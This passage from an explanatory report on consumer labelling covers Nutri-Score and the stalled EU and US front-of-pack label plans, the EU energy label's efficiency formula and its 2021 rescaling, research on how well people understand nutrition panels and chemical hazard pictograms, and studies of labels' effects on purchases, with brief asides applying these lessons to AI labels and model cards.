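The guidelines have not ended trade complaints either. WTO members challenged 46 food measures, most often labelling rules, in the committee on technical barriers to trade between 1995 and 2016, according to *International Trade and Investment and Food Systems*. *Food and nutrition labelling in Thailand* explains that the United States objected to the "stop sign" labels of Chile, Ecuador and Peru, arguing that they discourage people from eating products that do no harm in moderation. Food companies threatened Mexico with similar arguments under Articles 2.2 and 2.4 of the agreement on technical barriers to trade, but Mexico kept its octagonal labels. *Hollow Threats* counters that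 the agreement recognizes every member's right to protect health.

Compulsory labels are more exposed to such complaints than voluntary ones, because Articles 2.4 and 2.5 apply only to compulsory rules. Health advocates want compulsory labels most, partly because under a voluntary scheme the maker of a product that scores an E can leave the letter off. Shats, Berasi and colleagues (2025), in *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling*, counted at least 40 countries with front-of-pack systems by mid-2025 and found that industry particularly opposes compulsory labels that interpret the figures.

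### Why the EU's common label stalled

Regulation 1169/2011 lets member states recommend a front-of-pack design but not require one. In 2020 the European Commission promised to propose a single compulsory label by the end of 2022. Nutri-Score was the favourite, but no proposal followed, and in 2025 the Commission refused to commit to it.

Italy led the opposition, arguing that Nutri-Score discriminates against traditional Italian foods. Producers of cheese, cured ham and olive oil complain that a score per 100 g penalizes foods that people eat in small amounts. The complaint is partly fair, since people usually eat less Parmesan than lasagna in one sitting. But with a score per serving, a small enough serving makes almost any food look harmless, as with the cooking spray. Scoring every food per 100 g also lets shoppers compare products with different suggested portions.

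Other critics object to the formula itself. *Nutri-Score* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) reports accusations that the label misclassifies foods, and a dispute over dairy ratings after the revision. In June 2026 the dairy company Lactalis took Nutri-Score to the EU's Court of Justice. According to *Nutri-Score in the dock* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026), the company claims that the scheme breaches EU rules on packaging information by treating dairy unfairly and oversimplifying nutrition. Supporters answer that the label is meant to simplify to some extent, and several studies have found that shoppers understand it better than rival labels, including Italy's battery label.

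Nutri-Score works well for comparing two breakfast cereals, and Italy is right that a diet is more than a set of products ranked per 100 g. A compulsory EU label would have to put one of these considerations first for all 27 countries, each with its own food industry.

### The American proposal

The FDA proposed its own compulsory label, the "Nutrition Info" box, in January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration. The proposal was partly a response to a petition from advocacy groups, according to Covington's *FDA issues proposed rule on front of package nutrition labeling* (2025). The box would rate saturated fat, sodium and added sugars using the FDA's existing low and high cut-offs for the nutrition panel. Larger companies would have three years to comply and smaller ones four, the FDA announced.

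In December 2025 the FDA expected to issue the final rule the following spring, according to Food Engineering's *FDA Could Finalize Front-of-Pack Nutrition Label Rule in Spring 2026* (2025). By March a deputy commissioner was saying that "everything is on the table", including withdrawal. Keller and Heckman's *FDA signals potential reassessment of proposed front of package rule* (2026) also reports that Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, disliked the plan he had inherited and questioned its focus on saturated fat. New federal dietary guidelines had kept the advice to limit saturated fat but also encouraged people to eat more full-fat dairy and red meat. Officials have listed saturated fat on the nutrition panel for three decades without having to settle whether it deserves that focus, but they would have to settle it to print "High" on a package of cheese.

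In June 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wanted to redesign front-of-pack labels to help shoppers avoid ultra-processed foods, possibly with traffic lights (Crawford, 2026, *Kennedy signals new course for food labels as FDA nears definition*). Under the draft definition the administration published on 2 December, foods with certified colours or non-nutritive sweeteners automatically count as ultra-processed, and those with chemical preservatives or additives that change flavour or texture may count (Zimmerman, 2026, *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods*). A label based on this definition would depend mainly on the ingredient list, so the quantities on the nutrition panel would matter much less.

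The former FDA official Susan Mayne sees legal and scientific obstacles to a label for ultra-processed foods. Requiring companies to call their products ultra-processed could violate the First Amendment, and no country has yet required it. The definition could also cover yogurt thickened with pectin, a fibre found in citrus fruit. In *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods*, Mayne (2026) argues that the FDA should finish the 2025 rule first. When reporters asked about labelling, Kennedy pointed to that proposal, which the FDA has not finalized.

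*Food Labeling Reform Is Back* (Abern, 2026) reports that members of Congress reintroduced a bill in April 2026 to expand front-of-pack disclosures, but that it had not moved beyond committee as of June. Keller and Heckman report that Codex delegates argued about ultra-processed foods at their 2026 session but began no new work on them.

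## How did energy labels spread, and why did Europe have to reset its scale?

Energy labels also turn quantities into a grade, but they spread widely because hardly anyone objects to a fridge that uses less electricity. Governments have had more to argue about with food, such as whether cheese deserves a warning. The main problem with energy labels came later, when manufacturers had improved their appliances so much that nearly all of them earned the top grade and the letter no longer helped people choose.

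### How a fridge gets its letter

A fridge's efficiency index compares its yearly electricity use with that of a reference appliance, which exists only on paper. Suppliers calculate the reference figure from a formula, which appears in its corrected form in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016* (2020):

reference = C × D × sum over compartments of [A × B × (v ÷ V) × (N + V × r × M)]

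V is the total volume and v is the volume of one compartment. N and M are fixed numbers for each type of compartment. r is the difference between a room temperature of 24 °C and the compartment's target temperature, divided by 20. The other letters are allowances: A for automatic defrosting, B for appliances built into a kitchen unit, C for combining fridge and freezer in one cabinet, and D for extra doors.

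A freestanding, self-defrosting model with two doors might have 250 litres of fresh-food space at 4 °C and a 100-litre freezer at −18 °C. The freezer is 42 degrees colder than the room, so it has an r of 2.1, while the fresh-food space has an r of 1.0.

- Fresh food: (250 ÷ 350) × (75 + 350 × 1.0 × 0.12) = 83.6
- Freezer: 1.10 × (100 ÷ 350) × (138 + 350 × 2.1 × 0.15) = 78.0
- Reference: 1.55 × (83.6 + 78.0) = about 250 kWh a year

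Suppose a laboratory measures 0.30 kWh a day in the room at 16 °C and 0.56 kWh in the room at 32 °C. The average is 0.43 kWh a day, or 157 kWh a year. That is 63% of the reference, so the fridge belongs in class C. The class limits for this model are:

| Class | Index | Yearly use of this model (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 41 | up to 103 |
| B | over 41, up to 51 | up to 128 |
| C | over 51, up to 64 | up to 160 |
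| D | over 64, up to 80 | up to 200 |
| E | over 80, up to 100 | up to 250 |
| F | over 100, up to 125 | up to 313 |
| G | over 125 | above 313 |

The allowances can change the letter. If the owner had to defrost the freezer by hand, the factor of 1.10 would drop out and the reference would fall to 239 kWh. A fridge with the same volumes and consumption would then have an index of 66 and be in class D. The allowance is reasonable, because automatic defrosting uses electricity, but it means two fridges that cost the same to run can get different letters.

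The United States and Canada instead account for such features by dividing fridges and freezers into 42 categories, each with its own requirement, according to *Status of Domestic Refrigerator Regulations* (2022), a summary by 4E TCP, a group of governments that cooperate on appliance efficiency under the International Energy Agency (IEA).

### From national schemes to more than 120 countries

Governments began to regulate the energy use of appliances after the 1973 oil crisis. The United States enacted the first minimum efficiency standards in 1975, and Japan followed in 1979 (IEA, *State of Energy Policy 2026*, 2026). European governments adopted their first common framework for energy labels in 1979. Australia launched a label in 1986 and extended it nationwide in 1992 (Australian Department of Industry, *Energy Standards and Labelling Programs Throughout the World in 2013*, 2014). The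 EU's 1992 directive led to the A to G label, which first appeared on fridges in 1994 (European Commission, *In focus*, 2025).

The number of countries with energy-efficiency standards or labels has risen steadily, though the counts measure slightly different things. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gave 57 countries by 2004. The IEA counted more than 80 in 2015 and more than 120 in its *Achievements of Energy Efficiency Appliance and Equipment Standards and Labelling Programmes* (2021). Its latest figure is more than 130 by 2025, but that covers countries with at least one minimum efficiency standard, which might apply to cars or motors and need not involve a label. U4E, a UN programme for efficient appliances, counts over 120 countries that have adopted labels or are developing them, so the number with a label already in shops is probably lower.

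Many of these countries borrowed the European design. Coolproducts, a European campaign for efficient appliances, cites a 2014 study for the European Commission which found that 53% of the 59 countries outside the EU with energy labels had copied the EU label fully or in part. They included Brazil, China, Korea, Russia and South Africa.

Countries often copied the look of the label without its class limits, so an A could mean different things in different countries. In Brazil, for example, A was by 2021 the least efficient refrigerator class that shops could still sell, according to *Revising the Brazilian Labeling Program for Refrigerators* (2021) by CLASP, a non-profit that advises governments on appliances. CLASP suggested showing A at the bottom of the scale to make this clear. There are also good reasons not to copy the design. Harrington (1997) argued in *Appliance Energy Labels from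 Around the World* that a label has to suit local culture and economic conditions to succeed.

### Why the test travelled further than the label

The refrigerator test has spread more consistently than the coloured scale. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes technical standards for electrical products, publishes it as IEC 62552. By 2022 Australia, China, Japan, Korea, the EU, Switzerland and the UK used it, and New Zealand was about to. U4E's model rules for countries writing their first refrigerator regulations also use it.

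A government that adopts the IEC test gives up very little, because it can still choose its own class limits and label. Manufacturers gain more, since they can design one product for several markets. Coolproducts adds that countries save the time and money of developing good standards themselves.

The test allows for different climates by letting each government weight the results from the cooler and warmer test rooms to match its own typical kitchen. Australia's label uses 22 °C, China's 23.7 °C, and Japan's and Korea's 25 °C. The EU weights the two results equally, which corresponds to 24 °C. Assuming energy use rises in a straight line between the two measurements, the fridge-freezer above would use about 145 kWh a year in Australia, 155 in China, 157 in the EU and 163 in Japan. The printed figures would differ more, because countries also vary in how they count the extra energy used when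 people put in warm food or open the door. But anyone with both laboratory results could do most of the conversion, much as one can convert an American nutrition panel into a European one.

That conversion fails for the United States and Canada. Their laboratories test at a single room temperature of 32.2 °C, with the freezer at −15 °C instead of −18 °C and the fresh-food space at 3.3 °C instead of 4 °C. A manufacturer therefore has to test the same fridge twice to sell it in both the United States and Europe. Australia weights its minimum standards, though not its label, to 32 °C so that they can match North American levels, according to Waide (2021), *Background document to PEET 2021 discussion of domestic refrigeration appliances*.

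The IEC gave government officials a common way to test fridges, but each country still sets its own thresholds for energy classes. Waide's list of questions for those officials included why the thresholds differed so much.

### How A filled up

The EU's label gave manufacturers a reason to earn an A rating, and minimum standards pushed the least efficient models off the market. Sales of A-rated appliances rose markedly between 1999 and 2000, according to CLASP (2021), and A-rated products generally had a much larger market share in countries that offered rebates or other incentives.

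The EU then added grades above A. Fridges got A+ and A++ in 2003. In 2010 negotiators made a last-minute deal to allow A+, A++ and A+++ for all product categories, according to *Revising EU energy label* by ECOS, an environmental group that works on standards. ECOS calls the negotiations "somehow traumatic" and says the result satisfied neither industry nor campaigners. ZEW, a German economic research institute, reports in *New Power Efficiency Label Released by the EU Is Little Informative* that about 90% of electrical devices carried an A by then.

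Adding classes above A let manufacturers keep the grades on existing products and aim for higher ones on new models. But the upper classes filled up too. The Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, feared that about a third of all appliances would carry A++ or A+++ by the end of 2012. The best available class also varied by product type, from A to A+++, so shoppers couldn't tell whether an A+ was the best of its kind without checking the rest of the scale.

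### Did buyers care about the extra pluses?

Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012), in *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco‐labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*, tested the plus classes with a survey about televisions. Half of the participants saw the plain A to G scale, and the other half saw the plus classes in an otherwise identical survey. Across 2,244 observations, the plain scale had more influence on people's choices.

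Energy efficiency and price mattered about equally to participants under the old scale, but efficiency became significantly less important relative to price under the new one. ZEW's *New European Union Energy Label Slows Down Sales of Energy-Saving Appliances* reports that consumers were not willing to pay more for an efficient appliance with the new label. This suggests that buyers cared less about the step from A to A+++ than about the step from a lower letter to A. Wüstenhagen's explanation was that the slight distinctions among the A classes reassured people that any product's energy use was fine, so they focused on other things, such as a low price.

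A survey about televisions is weaker evidence than sales records, because nobody in it spends their own money. Participants also knew the A to G scale well and were seeing the plus classes for the first time, which could explain part of the difference. But a later study by Corinne Faure and colleagues makes unfamiliarity a less likely explanation. In 2021, after Europeans had used the plus classes for about a decade, the team found that people were willing to pay more for top-rated refrigerators with the new A to G label than with the label it replaced.

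### The reset of March 2021

Australia regraded its scale in 2000, fourteen years after its label first appeared, while the EU took 27 years. *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) ordered a return to an A to G scale for every labelled product, beginning with those whose top classes were most crowded. Fridges, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions moved to the new scale on 1 March 2021, and lamps followed that September.

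The regulation requires the Commission to set each new scale so that it expects no product to reach A at the start and most models to take at least ten years to get there. For products that improve quickly, it must leave B empty as well. Many appliances therefore dropped several classes when the scale was reset, even though they had not changed, and a former A+++ could become a B or a C.

To limit the confusion, the EU confined the overlap between the two scales mostly to the packaging. From November 2020, suppliers had to ship each fridge with both labels, so a fridge bought that winter might have come with an A+++ label and a C label. Shops could not display the new label before 1 March 2021, and then had 14 working days to replace the old ones on the shelf and online. Faure and colleagues found that showing people both labels did not raise their willingness to pay for efficient models,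 which was a good reason to keep the overlap short.

In a survey for the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026), 63% of dealers called the change to the new labels easy or very easy, although lighting manufacturers struggled to relabel goods already in transit. Governments also had to run information campaigns, and COVID-19 restrictions hampered some of these campaigns.

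The EU often changed the test and the calculation along with the scale, so buyers could rarely convert an old rating into a new one. If it had changed only the class limits, a shop assistant could have explained that an old A+++ was now a C. The two labels could even show different kilowatt-hours for the same fridge. The new label includes the number of the regulation that sets its scale, but in 6-point type.

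The reset also posed a problem for subsidies, because a grant for "A-rated" fridges would have had nothing to fund in March 2021. EU law instead directs national incentives to the two highest classes that contain a significant number of products, or to any class above them, so governments can keep the same rule after each reset.

### The product register and the sales it leaves out

The same regulation created the register behind the QR code on each label. Suppliers must enter a model before they can sell it in the EU. The public can see the label and the product information sheet, but only the Commission and national inspectors can see the test measurements and calculations. The register now holds about two million models and had 6.6 million visits in 2025, mostly through the QR codes. The Commission had expected the register to cost €3 million to set up and €300,000 a year to run, but by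 2024 the yearly budget was €1.9 million. In June 2026 the Commission proposed to rely more on digital labels, so that suppliers would no longer have to print one for every unit, according to *European Commission proposes simpler energy labelling rules* (2026) by EHPA, Europe's heat pump association.

The register was also supposed to help the Commission decide when to reset a scale again. Under the regulation, the Commission must review a label once it estimates that 30% of the units sold are in class A, or 50% in A and B, provided it expects further technical progress. But suppliers do not have to report sales, so the register shows how many models are in each class, not how many units were sold. Because a single popular model can outsell a hundred obscure ones, officials need sales data from elsewhere.

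### Deciding in advance when a scale will change

Within six years of the review, 90% of registered washing machine models had reached class A on the new scale, although the Commission was supposed to allow at least ten years for a majority to get there. By contrast, a quarter of electronic display models are still in class G. Fridges, lamps and dishwashers have developed largely as planned.

The long delay before 2021 suggests that whoever creates a graded label should set rules in advance for when and how its scale will be reset. Otherwise every reset has to be negotiated anew, and manufacturers with top grades have the most to lose. An energy rating for AI models would need such rules from the start.

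The EU's version shows that the rule also needs a realistic timetable. After the Commission estimates that a class is too full, it has up to 36 months to finish its review study. For the labels it revised in 2019, it took four to five years to go from starting the review to publishing the new label. If a washing-machine review began in 2027 and took as long, shops would keep selling machines that nearly all carry an A until at least 2031. Many other labels are already late. The Commission missed the 2023 deadline for ovens, air conditioners and several other products, and heaters may keep their plus classes until 2030 or later. A household can therefore buy a new fridge with a C and a heat pump with an A+++, and be unable to tell from the letters which is more efficient for its kind.

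Legislators could avoid the long review by tightening the class limits by a set amount on a set date, but they would have to predict how fast each product will improve. The Commission misjudged this for washing machines and displays, expecting too much improvement from one and too little from the other. A trigger based on sales adapts better to the market, as long as suppliers have to report their sales and officials have a firm deadline to act on the figures.

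## What makes a label understood or ignored?

Even an energy scale that regulators reset on time helps only people who notice and understand it. Readers also have to remember a label when the container is out of reach. Surveys are a poor way to find where labels fail, because people misjudge what they have read and often prefer formats they use badly.

### What people look at

Graham and Jeffery's *Location, location, location* (2011) compared what shoppers report with what they do. An eye-tracking camera recorded where 203 adults looked on a screen as they went on a simulated shopping trip and decided whether to buy each product. According to Time's *Study*, the screen had one column for a picture of the food with its ingredients, one for the price with a description, and one for the Nutrition Facts panel. In a survey afterwards, the participants reported reading more of the panel than the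 camera had recorded.

Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since someone who checks labels at the supermarket might not bother in a simulation. The results on position don't depend on anyone's memory. People looked more at panels in the centre of the screen than at those on the sides, and more at the top lines of a panel than at the bottom ones. On the American panel, calories are near the top and vitamins and minerals at the bottom, so whoever sets the order of the lines influences which nutrients people see.

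People can also underestimate what they have seen. The University of Surrey's *Are calorie labels on menus worth it?* describes 36 diners who chose meals from a pub menu, first without calorie figures and then with them. Nearly half did not think they had seen the figures, although many of them had looked at them briefly. They still chose what they wanted, so a brief look is weak evidence that a label has informed anyone.

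The position of a label can affect how much people use it. *The effect of spatial location of calorie information* (2019) reports an experiment in which people chose lunch from a menu without knowing they were in a study. Those whose menus listed calories ordered 11% fewer calories than a control group, and the effect was strongest when the figure was just to the right of the price in a matching font. Diners probably look at the price anyway, so they see a number beside it without searching.

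The evidence on size is less direct. *A review of the findings and theories on surface size effects* covers 19 eye-movement studies, but most of them used print advertisements, and reading a magazine is very different from handling a solvent. A minimum type size, like the one in the EU's chemical rules, ensures that people can read a label once they look at it but does less to make them look.

Colour and strong wording seem to help people notice labels. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* pooled studies of food labels and compared the odds that people noticed them with the odds in a control group. The odds were about 2.6 times as high for traffic-light labels, 3 times for nutrient warnings, 5.7 times for Nutri-Score and 6 times for health warnings. If half of a control group noticed the nutrition information, sixfold odds would mean that about six in seven people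 noticed the health warning. The estimates are imprecise, and the one for health warnings ranges from 3 to 12. They also rely on people's own reports, which were unreliable in both Minnesota and Surrey.

Some people notice and understand a label but still don't use it. *Parents’ subjective understanding, use, reasons for non-use and perceived effectiveness* reports the reasons given by 116 German parents who said they understood Nutri-Score but did not use it. Of these parents, 40% had no interest in it, 33% thought it was no use to them, and only 8% blamed a lack of time. A clearer design would not change much for most of these parents.

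### Why the most popular format may not be the best

The FDA faced a similar problem when it designed the Nutrition Facts panel. Its food centre, CFSAN, has published summaries of the experiments done for the panel. In 1992 Alan Levy, Sara Fein and Raymond Schucker reported on 1,460 shoppers, recruited in malls, who compared products using five label formats. They measured how accurately and quickly the shoppers spotted nutrient differences, how often they saw differences that did not exist, and whether they could pick the more nutritious product.

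The plainest format, which had no aids to interpretation, produced the best results, but shoppers liked it least. Their favourite format described nutrient levels with adjectives. Adding reference values or other aids made a format more popular but left performance unchanged or made it worse.

In smaller focus groups, forty consumers gave FDA researchers different advice. They said that adjectives such as "high" and "low" could mislead and that pie charts were no use. They preferred a layout much like the final panel's, with two columns of numbers, one for the amount in a serving and one for the reference value or the share of it.

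Levy, Fein and Schucker (1996) tested seven formats on a wider set of tasks, including checking a health claim and balancing nutrients over a day. Formats with percentages beat formats with metric amounts on some tasks, particularly diet planning, even when the metric formats came with aids. The two formats people liked most were metric ones with an aid, so popularity was again a poor predictor of performance.

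Percentages help with planning. A shopper who reads "37%" on the lasagna's sodium line knows that 63% of the day's limit is left, while one who reads only "850 mg" has to know the limit and do the division. Milligrams work as well for comparing two lasagnas, since 850 mg against 600 mg is as easy to judge as 37% against 26%.

Arithmetic also explains much of the pattern in a later study by Levy and Fein (1998). Most consumers (78%) compared two products accurately, and 58% judged claims about nutrient levels correctly. Only 45% could balance nutrients over a whole day, and 20% could calculate a single food's contribution to a day's diet. People over 55, people with less education and people with a diet-related illness did worse, so some of the people with the most reason to use the panel were the least able to use it. Levy and Fein recommended dietary advice that avoids calculation.

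Front-of-pack labels remove the calculation, but surveys of what people like are still a poor way to choose between them. In *Consumers’ Perceptions of Five Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Talati, Egnell and colleagues, 2019), 12,015 people in 12 countries each rated one of five designs, and traffic lights got the most favourable ratings. In a Swiss trial reported in *Compared to other front-of-pack nutrition labels*, Nutri-Score informed people best about nutritional quality, but people's opinions of the five labels barely differed. Each person saw only one label, so the similar ratings may reflect approval of front-of-pack labels in general.

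The best label design depends on the task. *Do Individuals Use Nutrition Labels on Food Packages to Make Healthy Choices?* reports that people judged how healthy a food was most efficiently and reliably with a single summary score, and worst with Daily Value figures. That seems to contradict the FDA's results, but judging one food quickly is a different task from planning a day's meals. The University of Arkansas' *Not All 'Front-of-Package' Nutrition Information Produces the Same Effect* reports that specific quantities suited people evaluating one product, while evaluative marks suited people comparing several.

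### Which hazard symbols people know

Hazard symbols should need no arithmetic and little reading. The United Nations' *Comprehensibility Testing Methodology* (2002) gives countries a way to test whether people understand GHS labels and data sheets, with particular attention to workers and consumers in developing countries. Two common benchmarks are the American standard ANSI Z535, under which at least 85% of people should understand a symbol, and the international standard ISO 3864, which sets the figure at 67%.

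Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of the Comprehensibility of Chemical Hazard Communication Tools*, showed the nine GHS pictograms to 150 industrial workers, supervisors and managers in Malaysia. Mehrifar, Ramezanifar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards*, tested 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran on 11 signs. Taskingul, Kiran and Emerce (2024), in *Comparison of Health Complaints, Occupational Risks, and Occupational Health Practices*, surveyed 608 healthcare workers at a Turkish hospital. The shares who knew six of the symbols were:

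| Symbol | Malaysian industry | Tehran cleaners | Turkish hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flammable | 99.3% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Toxic | 94.7% | 77.9% | 50.7% |
| Explosive | 69.3% | 70.6% | 55.6% |
| Harmful or irritant | 73.3% | 25.0% | 7.9% |
| Oxidizing | 28.0% | 51.5% | 17.3% |
| Gas under pressure | 27.3% | 38.2% | 14.8% |

The ranking within each column is more reliable than the differences between columns, because the tests differed. In the Malaysian study, people explained each symbol in their own words. In the Tehran study, cleaners saw the meaning printed next to each sign and chose "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I do not know", which is an easier test. Even so, only the signs for flammable and environmental hazards reached 85% there. The cleaners all used detergents, but they knew the sign for skin irritants least.

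People recognize a flame because it is a picture of the danger. The oxidizer symbol is a flame over a circle, and almost half of the Malaysian respondents thought that it also meant "flammable". That mistake could be dangerous. An oxidizer makes other materials burn more fiercely, and a worker who thinks it is flammable might store it with flammable liquids.

Scores also depend on how strictly researchers mark the answers. *Chemical Hazard Communication Comprehensibility in South Africa* (London, Dalvie and Rother, 2012) reports that, counting partly correct answers, 98% of workers and consumers in a 2003 survey understood the skull and crossbones and 93% the flammable symbol. *Demographic determinants of chemical safety information recall in workers and consumers* (Sathar, 2015), a thesis on the same survey of 402 people, reports that 81% and 61% gave fully correct answers. Of the twelve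 symbols, only these two and the explosive symbol (54%) scored above 50%.

London and colleagues also counted critical confusions, answers so wrong they could lead to harm. These made up 5% or more of the answers for the corrosive and compressed gas symbols. An average score would not show these errors, even though a person who misreads a symbol this way may be in more danger than one who admits not knowing it.

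Professionals make such mistakes as well. Hermans, Monzote and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of the knowledge of graphical symbols*, asked 293 laboratory staff and students in Belgium, Cambodia, Cuba and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to explain 18 symbols from malaria test kits. Only three were understood by at least 67% of participants. The European standard described nearly all 18 symbols as self-evident to health professionals, yet just 10.9% understood "Do not reuse", a crossed-out 2. Several people thought it meant not to give the product to children under two.

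### Training, words and literacy

People often have to learn symbols that look obvious to their designers. In the malaria study, 94% of the Cuban participants, who had taken a biosafety course shortly before, understood the abstract "Biological risk" symbol, compared with 8% of the Congolese. At the Turkish hospital, staff with safety training knew more symbols than those without it. But general safety courses evidently do not teach every symbol, since 78.5% of the staff said they had received training on occupational risks and few of them can have known the irritant symbol.

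Experiments give stronger evidence than such comparisons, because trained staff may differ from untrained staff in other ways. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* (Sathar, Dalvie and Rother, 2016) describes two American experiments by Lesch, who taught people warning symbols by name or with an accident scenario. In the first, comprehension rose sharply, to 88% among adults under 36 and 68% among those aged 50 to 67. Training also helped in the second, but both age groups still got fewer than half the answers right.

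Only 34% of the South African respondents had any training on labels. Respondents often relied on co-workers and supervisors for information, so London and colleagues recommended using fellow workers as trainers. They also warned that unless workers understood labels better, the GHS would only make chemicals easier to trade.

Words beside a symbol reduce the need for training. When Hermans and colleagues showed 16 of the symbols on photographs of real packages, where dates, numbers and other details gave clues, people understood seven of them significantly better, but their understanding of "Do not reuse" did not improve at all. Hermans and colleagues recommended printing text with the symbols, as GHS labels already do with their hazard statements. Pictures also help people who can read the text. Boelhouwer (2013) found that people answered questions faster with data sheets and labels that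 had pictograms, although other benefits appeared only under some conditions.

The words on a label only help people who can read them. In South Africa, people who spoke or read English or Afrikaans remembered more of a label. Pictures can replace words only after people have been taught what the pictures mean. Sathar and colleagues describe another South African study, of 115 farm workers exposed to pesticides. More than half did not know that the pesticide label had pictograms, and only one of the ten pictograms, "wear gloves", scored above 50%. Workers without training interpreted the pictures based on their own surroundings.

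Less educated people have more trouble understanding even pictograms. In Malaysia, people with a degree averaged 7.2 out of 9 on the pictogram test, compared with 5.6 for those who had finished only secondary school. Longer documents were harder still. Ta and colleagues gave the same respondents a label and three safety data sheets, one of which matched it, and asked for details such as protective clothing and storage. Depending on the question, between 34% and 44% found the right information, although more than 95% had finished secondary school. Writers of AI model cards, which are closer to a data sheet than to a label, should not expect most readers to do better.

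### Remembering a warning, and seeing too many

People remember that a product is dangerous better than what to do about it. Researchers test memory by handing people a label, taking it away and asking what was on it. In Malaysia, 86% recalled a pictogram, 53% the hazard information and 51% the precautions. In South Africa, almost 80% recalled the skull and crossbones without prompting, but only 6% to 30% recalled the first-aid measures, depending on the measure and on whether they were prompted. A worker with solvent in their eyes may be unable to read the container or remember its first-aid instructions, so those instructions also need to be somewhere else.

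Memory of a warning can fade as the warning becomes familiar. In the surveys that Sathar and colleagues cite, no smokers mentioned graphic warnings unprompted before Australia put them on cigarette packs in 2006. The share was 14% that year, 9% in 2007 and 12% in 2008, so recall dipped and then partly recovered. But according to a CFSAN summary, the saccharin warning on diet soft drinks caused a small drop in sales that had not worn off by the end of the study.

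Too many warnings create a separate problem, and the usual example is California's Proposition 65. The law, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business need not warn if the exposure is low enough, but if it is sued, it has to prove that the exposure was that low. Private citizens can sue, and the law penalizes a missing warning but not an unnecessary one. A sign costs much less than a laboratory study or a lawyer, so a cautious company puts one up without measuring the exposure.

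Shoppers learn little about risk from a warning that appears on most products. Suppose 10 of the 100 products in a shop are dangerous. If only those 10 carry a warning, shoppers can tell exactly which ones they are. If 90 products carry it, including the 10, a product with a warning has a 1 in 9 chance of being dangerous, hardly different from the 1 in 10 for the whole shop, so it is reasonable for shoppers to ignore the warning.

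Defenders of the law can argue that it also pushes companies to remove listed chemicals, which would help people who never read the sign, but that benefit doesn't make the sign more informative. A law that required the same notice on every photograph edited with AI software, whether to remove dust or to invent a crowd, would have the same problem.

### Conditions for a label that people can use

The studies support these conditions for a new label, including one for AI:

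- The label should be where people already look, with its most important line at the top. Graham and Jeffery's shoppers looked most at the centre of the screen and the top of the panel.
- Designers should choose a format by how well people perform with it. Levy, Fein and Schucker's shoppers did best in 1992 with the format they liked least.
- Designers need to settle the reader's task first. The Arkansas researchers found that quantities suit a decision about one product and evaluative marks suit a comparison.
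- The label should leave no arithmetic to the reader, since only 20% of Levy and Fein's consumers could work out what one food contributed to a day's diet.
- Researchers should test each symbol on its future users, with open questions like those of Ta and colleagues, and count dangerous misreadings separately, as London and colleagues did.
- A symbol needs words beside it in a language its users read. Hermans and colleagues recommended this even for laboratory staff.
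- Training has to cover the symbols themselves. Most Turkish hospital staff had attended safety training, and fewer than one in twelve knew the irritant symbol.
- A warning should appear only above a threshold that somebody has measured. The case for this comes from the incentives in Proposition 65, and it is weaker than the others because no experiment described here tested it.

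## Do labels change purchases, products or safety?

People can notice and understand a label and still buy the same food. A label can change what people eat or use if buyers pick a different product or if makers change the product to earn a better label. This second change, called reformulation, also helps people who never read the package. A new labelling law usually leads to both changes at about the same time, so researchers have trouble separating their effects.

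*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries. Labels reduced consumers' energy intake by 6.6% and fat intake by 10.6%, and increased their vegetable intake by 13.5%. Manufacturers cut the sodium in their products by 8.9% and the artificial trans fat by 64.3%. The manufacturer figures come from only four studies of sodium and three of trans fat, and the sodium reduction could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to 17%. Trans fat was also unusually easy to remove, because most of it came from a single ingredient, partially hydrogenated oil.

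### Supermarkets and laboratories

In 2016 the French health authorities were choosing between four front-of-pack labels and asked researchers to compare them in shops. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment, in which the researchers put 1.9 million stickers on pastries, breads, canned meals and prepared dishes such as pizza. Forty supermarkets each used one of the four labels, and twenty had none. The researchers used loyalty-card records to measure how each shopper's purchases had changed since the same weeks of the previous year, and compared that change with the change in the shops without labels.

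Nutri-Score did best. Purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category rose by 14%, or about one extra purchase per category for every 48 shoppers over six weeks. Purchases of other products did not change significantly. The average nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought improved by 0.142 points on a 55-point scale, or about 2.5%, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Most of the improvement came from prepared dishes, where products differ most in nutritional quality and so shoppers can gain the most from switching.

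An earlier laboratory experiment by Crosetto and colleagues measured the effects of the same four labels on the same scale. Nutri-Score improved people's baskets by 2.65 points, almost 19 times as much as in the supermarkets. Across the four labels, the laboratory effects were on average 17 times as large. Dubois and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The laboratory participants chose food from a catalogue without labels and, minutes later, from the same catalogue with labels, so the labels stood out. Every product had a label, whereas in the shops manufacturers could decline to take part. The participants also knew researchers were watching, and the supermarket shoppers had several weeks to fall back into old habits.

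The laboratory results predicted fairly well which labels would work best, and Nutri-Score came first in both studies. Experiments of this kind are therefore useful for choosing between designs, but they are a poor basis for forecasting the size of a label's effect, and governments rely on such forecasts. One simulation used the laboratory results to estimate that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths from diet-related disease in France. Dubois and colleagues recommended rerunning it with the much smaller effects they found.

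Poor understanding does not explain the weak results. In the Nutri-Score shops, the share of shoppers who could rank three products correctly by nutritional quality rose from 56% to 89%, while it hardly changed in the shops without labels. Shoppers evidently learned which pizza was healthier, but most kept buying their usual one. With Nutri-Couleurs, a French version of the British traffic lights, the share fell from 61% to 28%, yet that label had the second-largest effect on purchases, after Nutri-Score. A test of understanding can therefore overstate or understate a label's effect on purchases.

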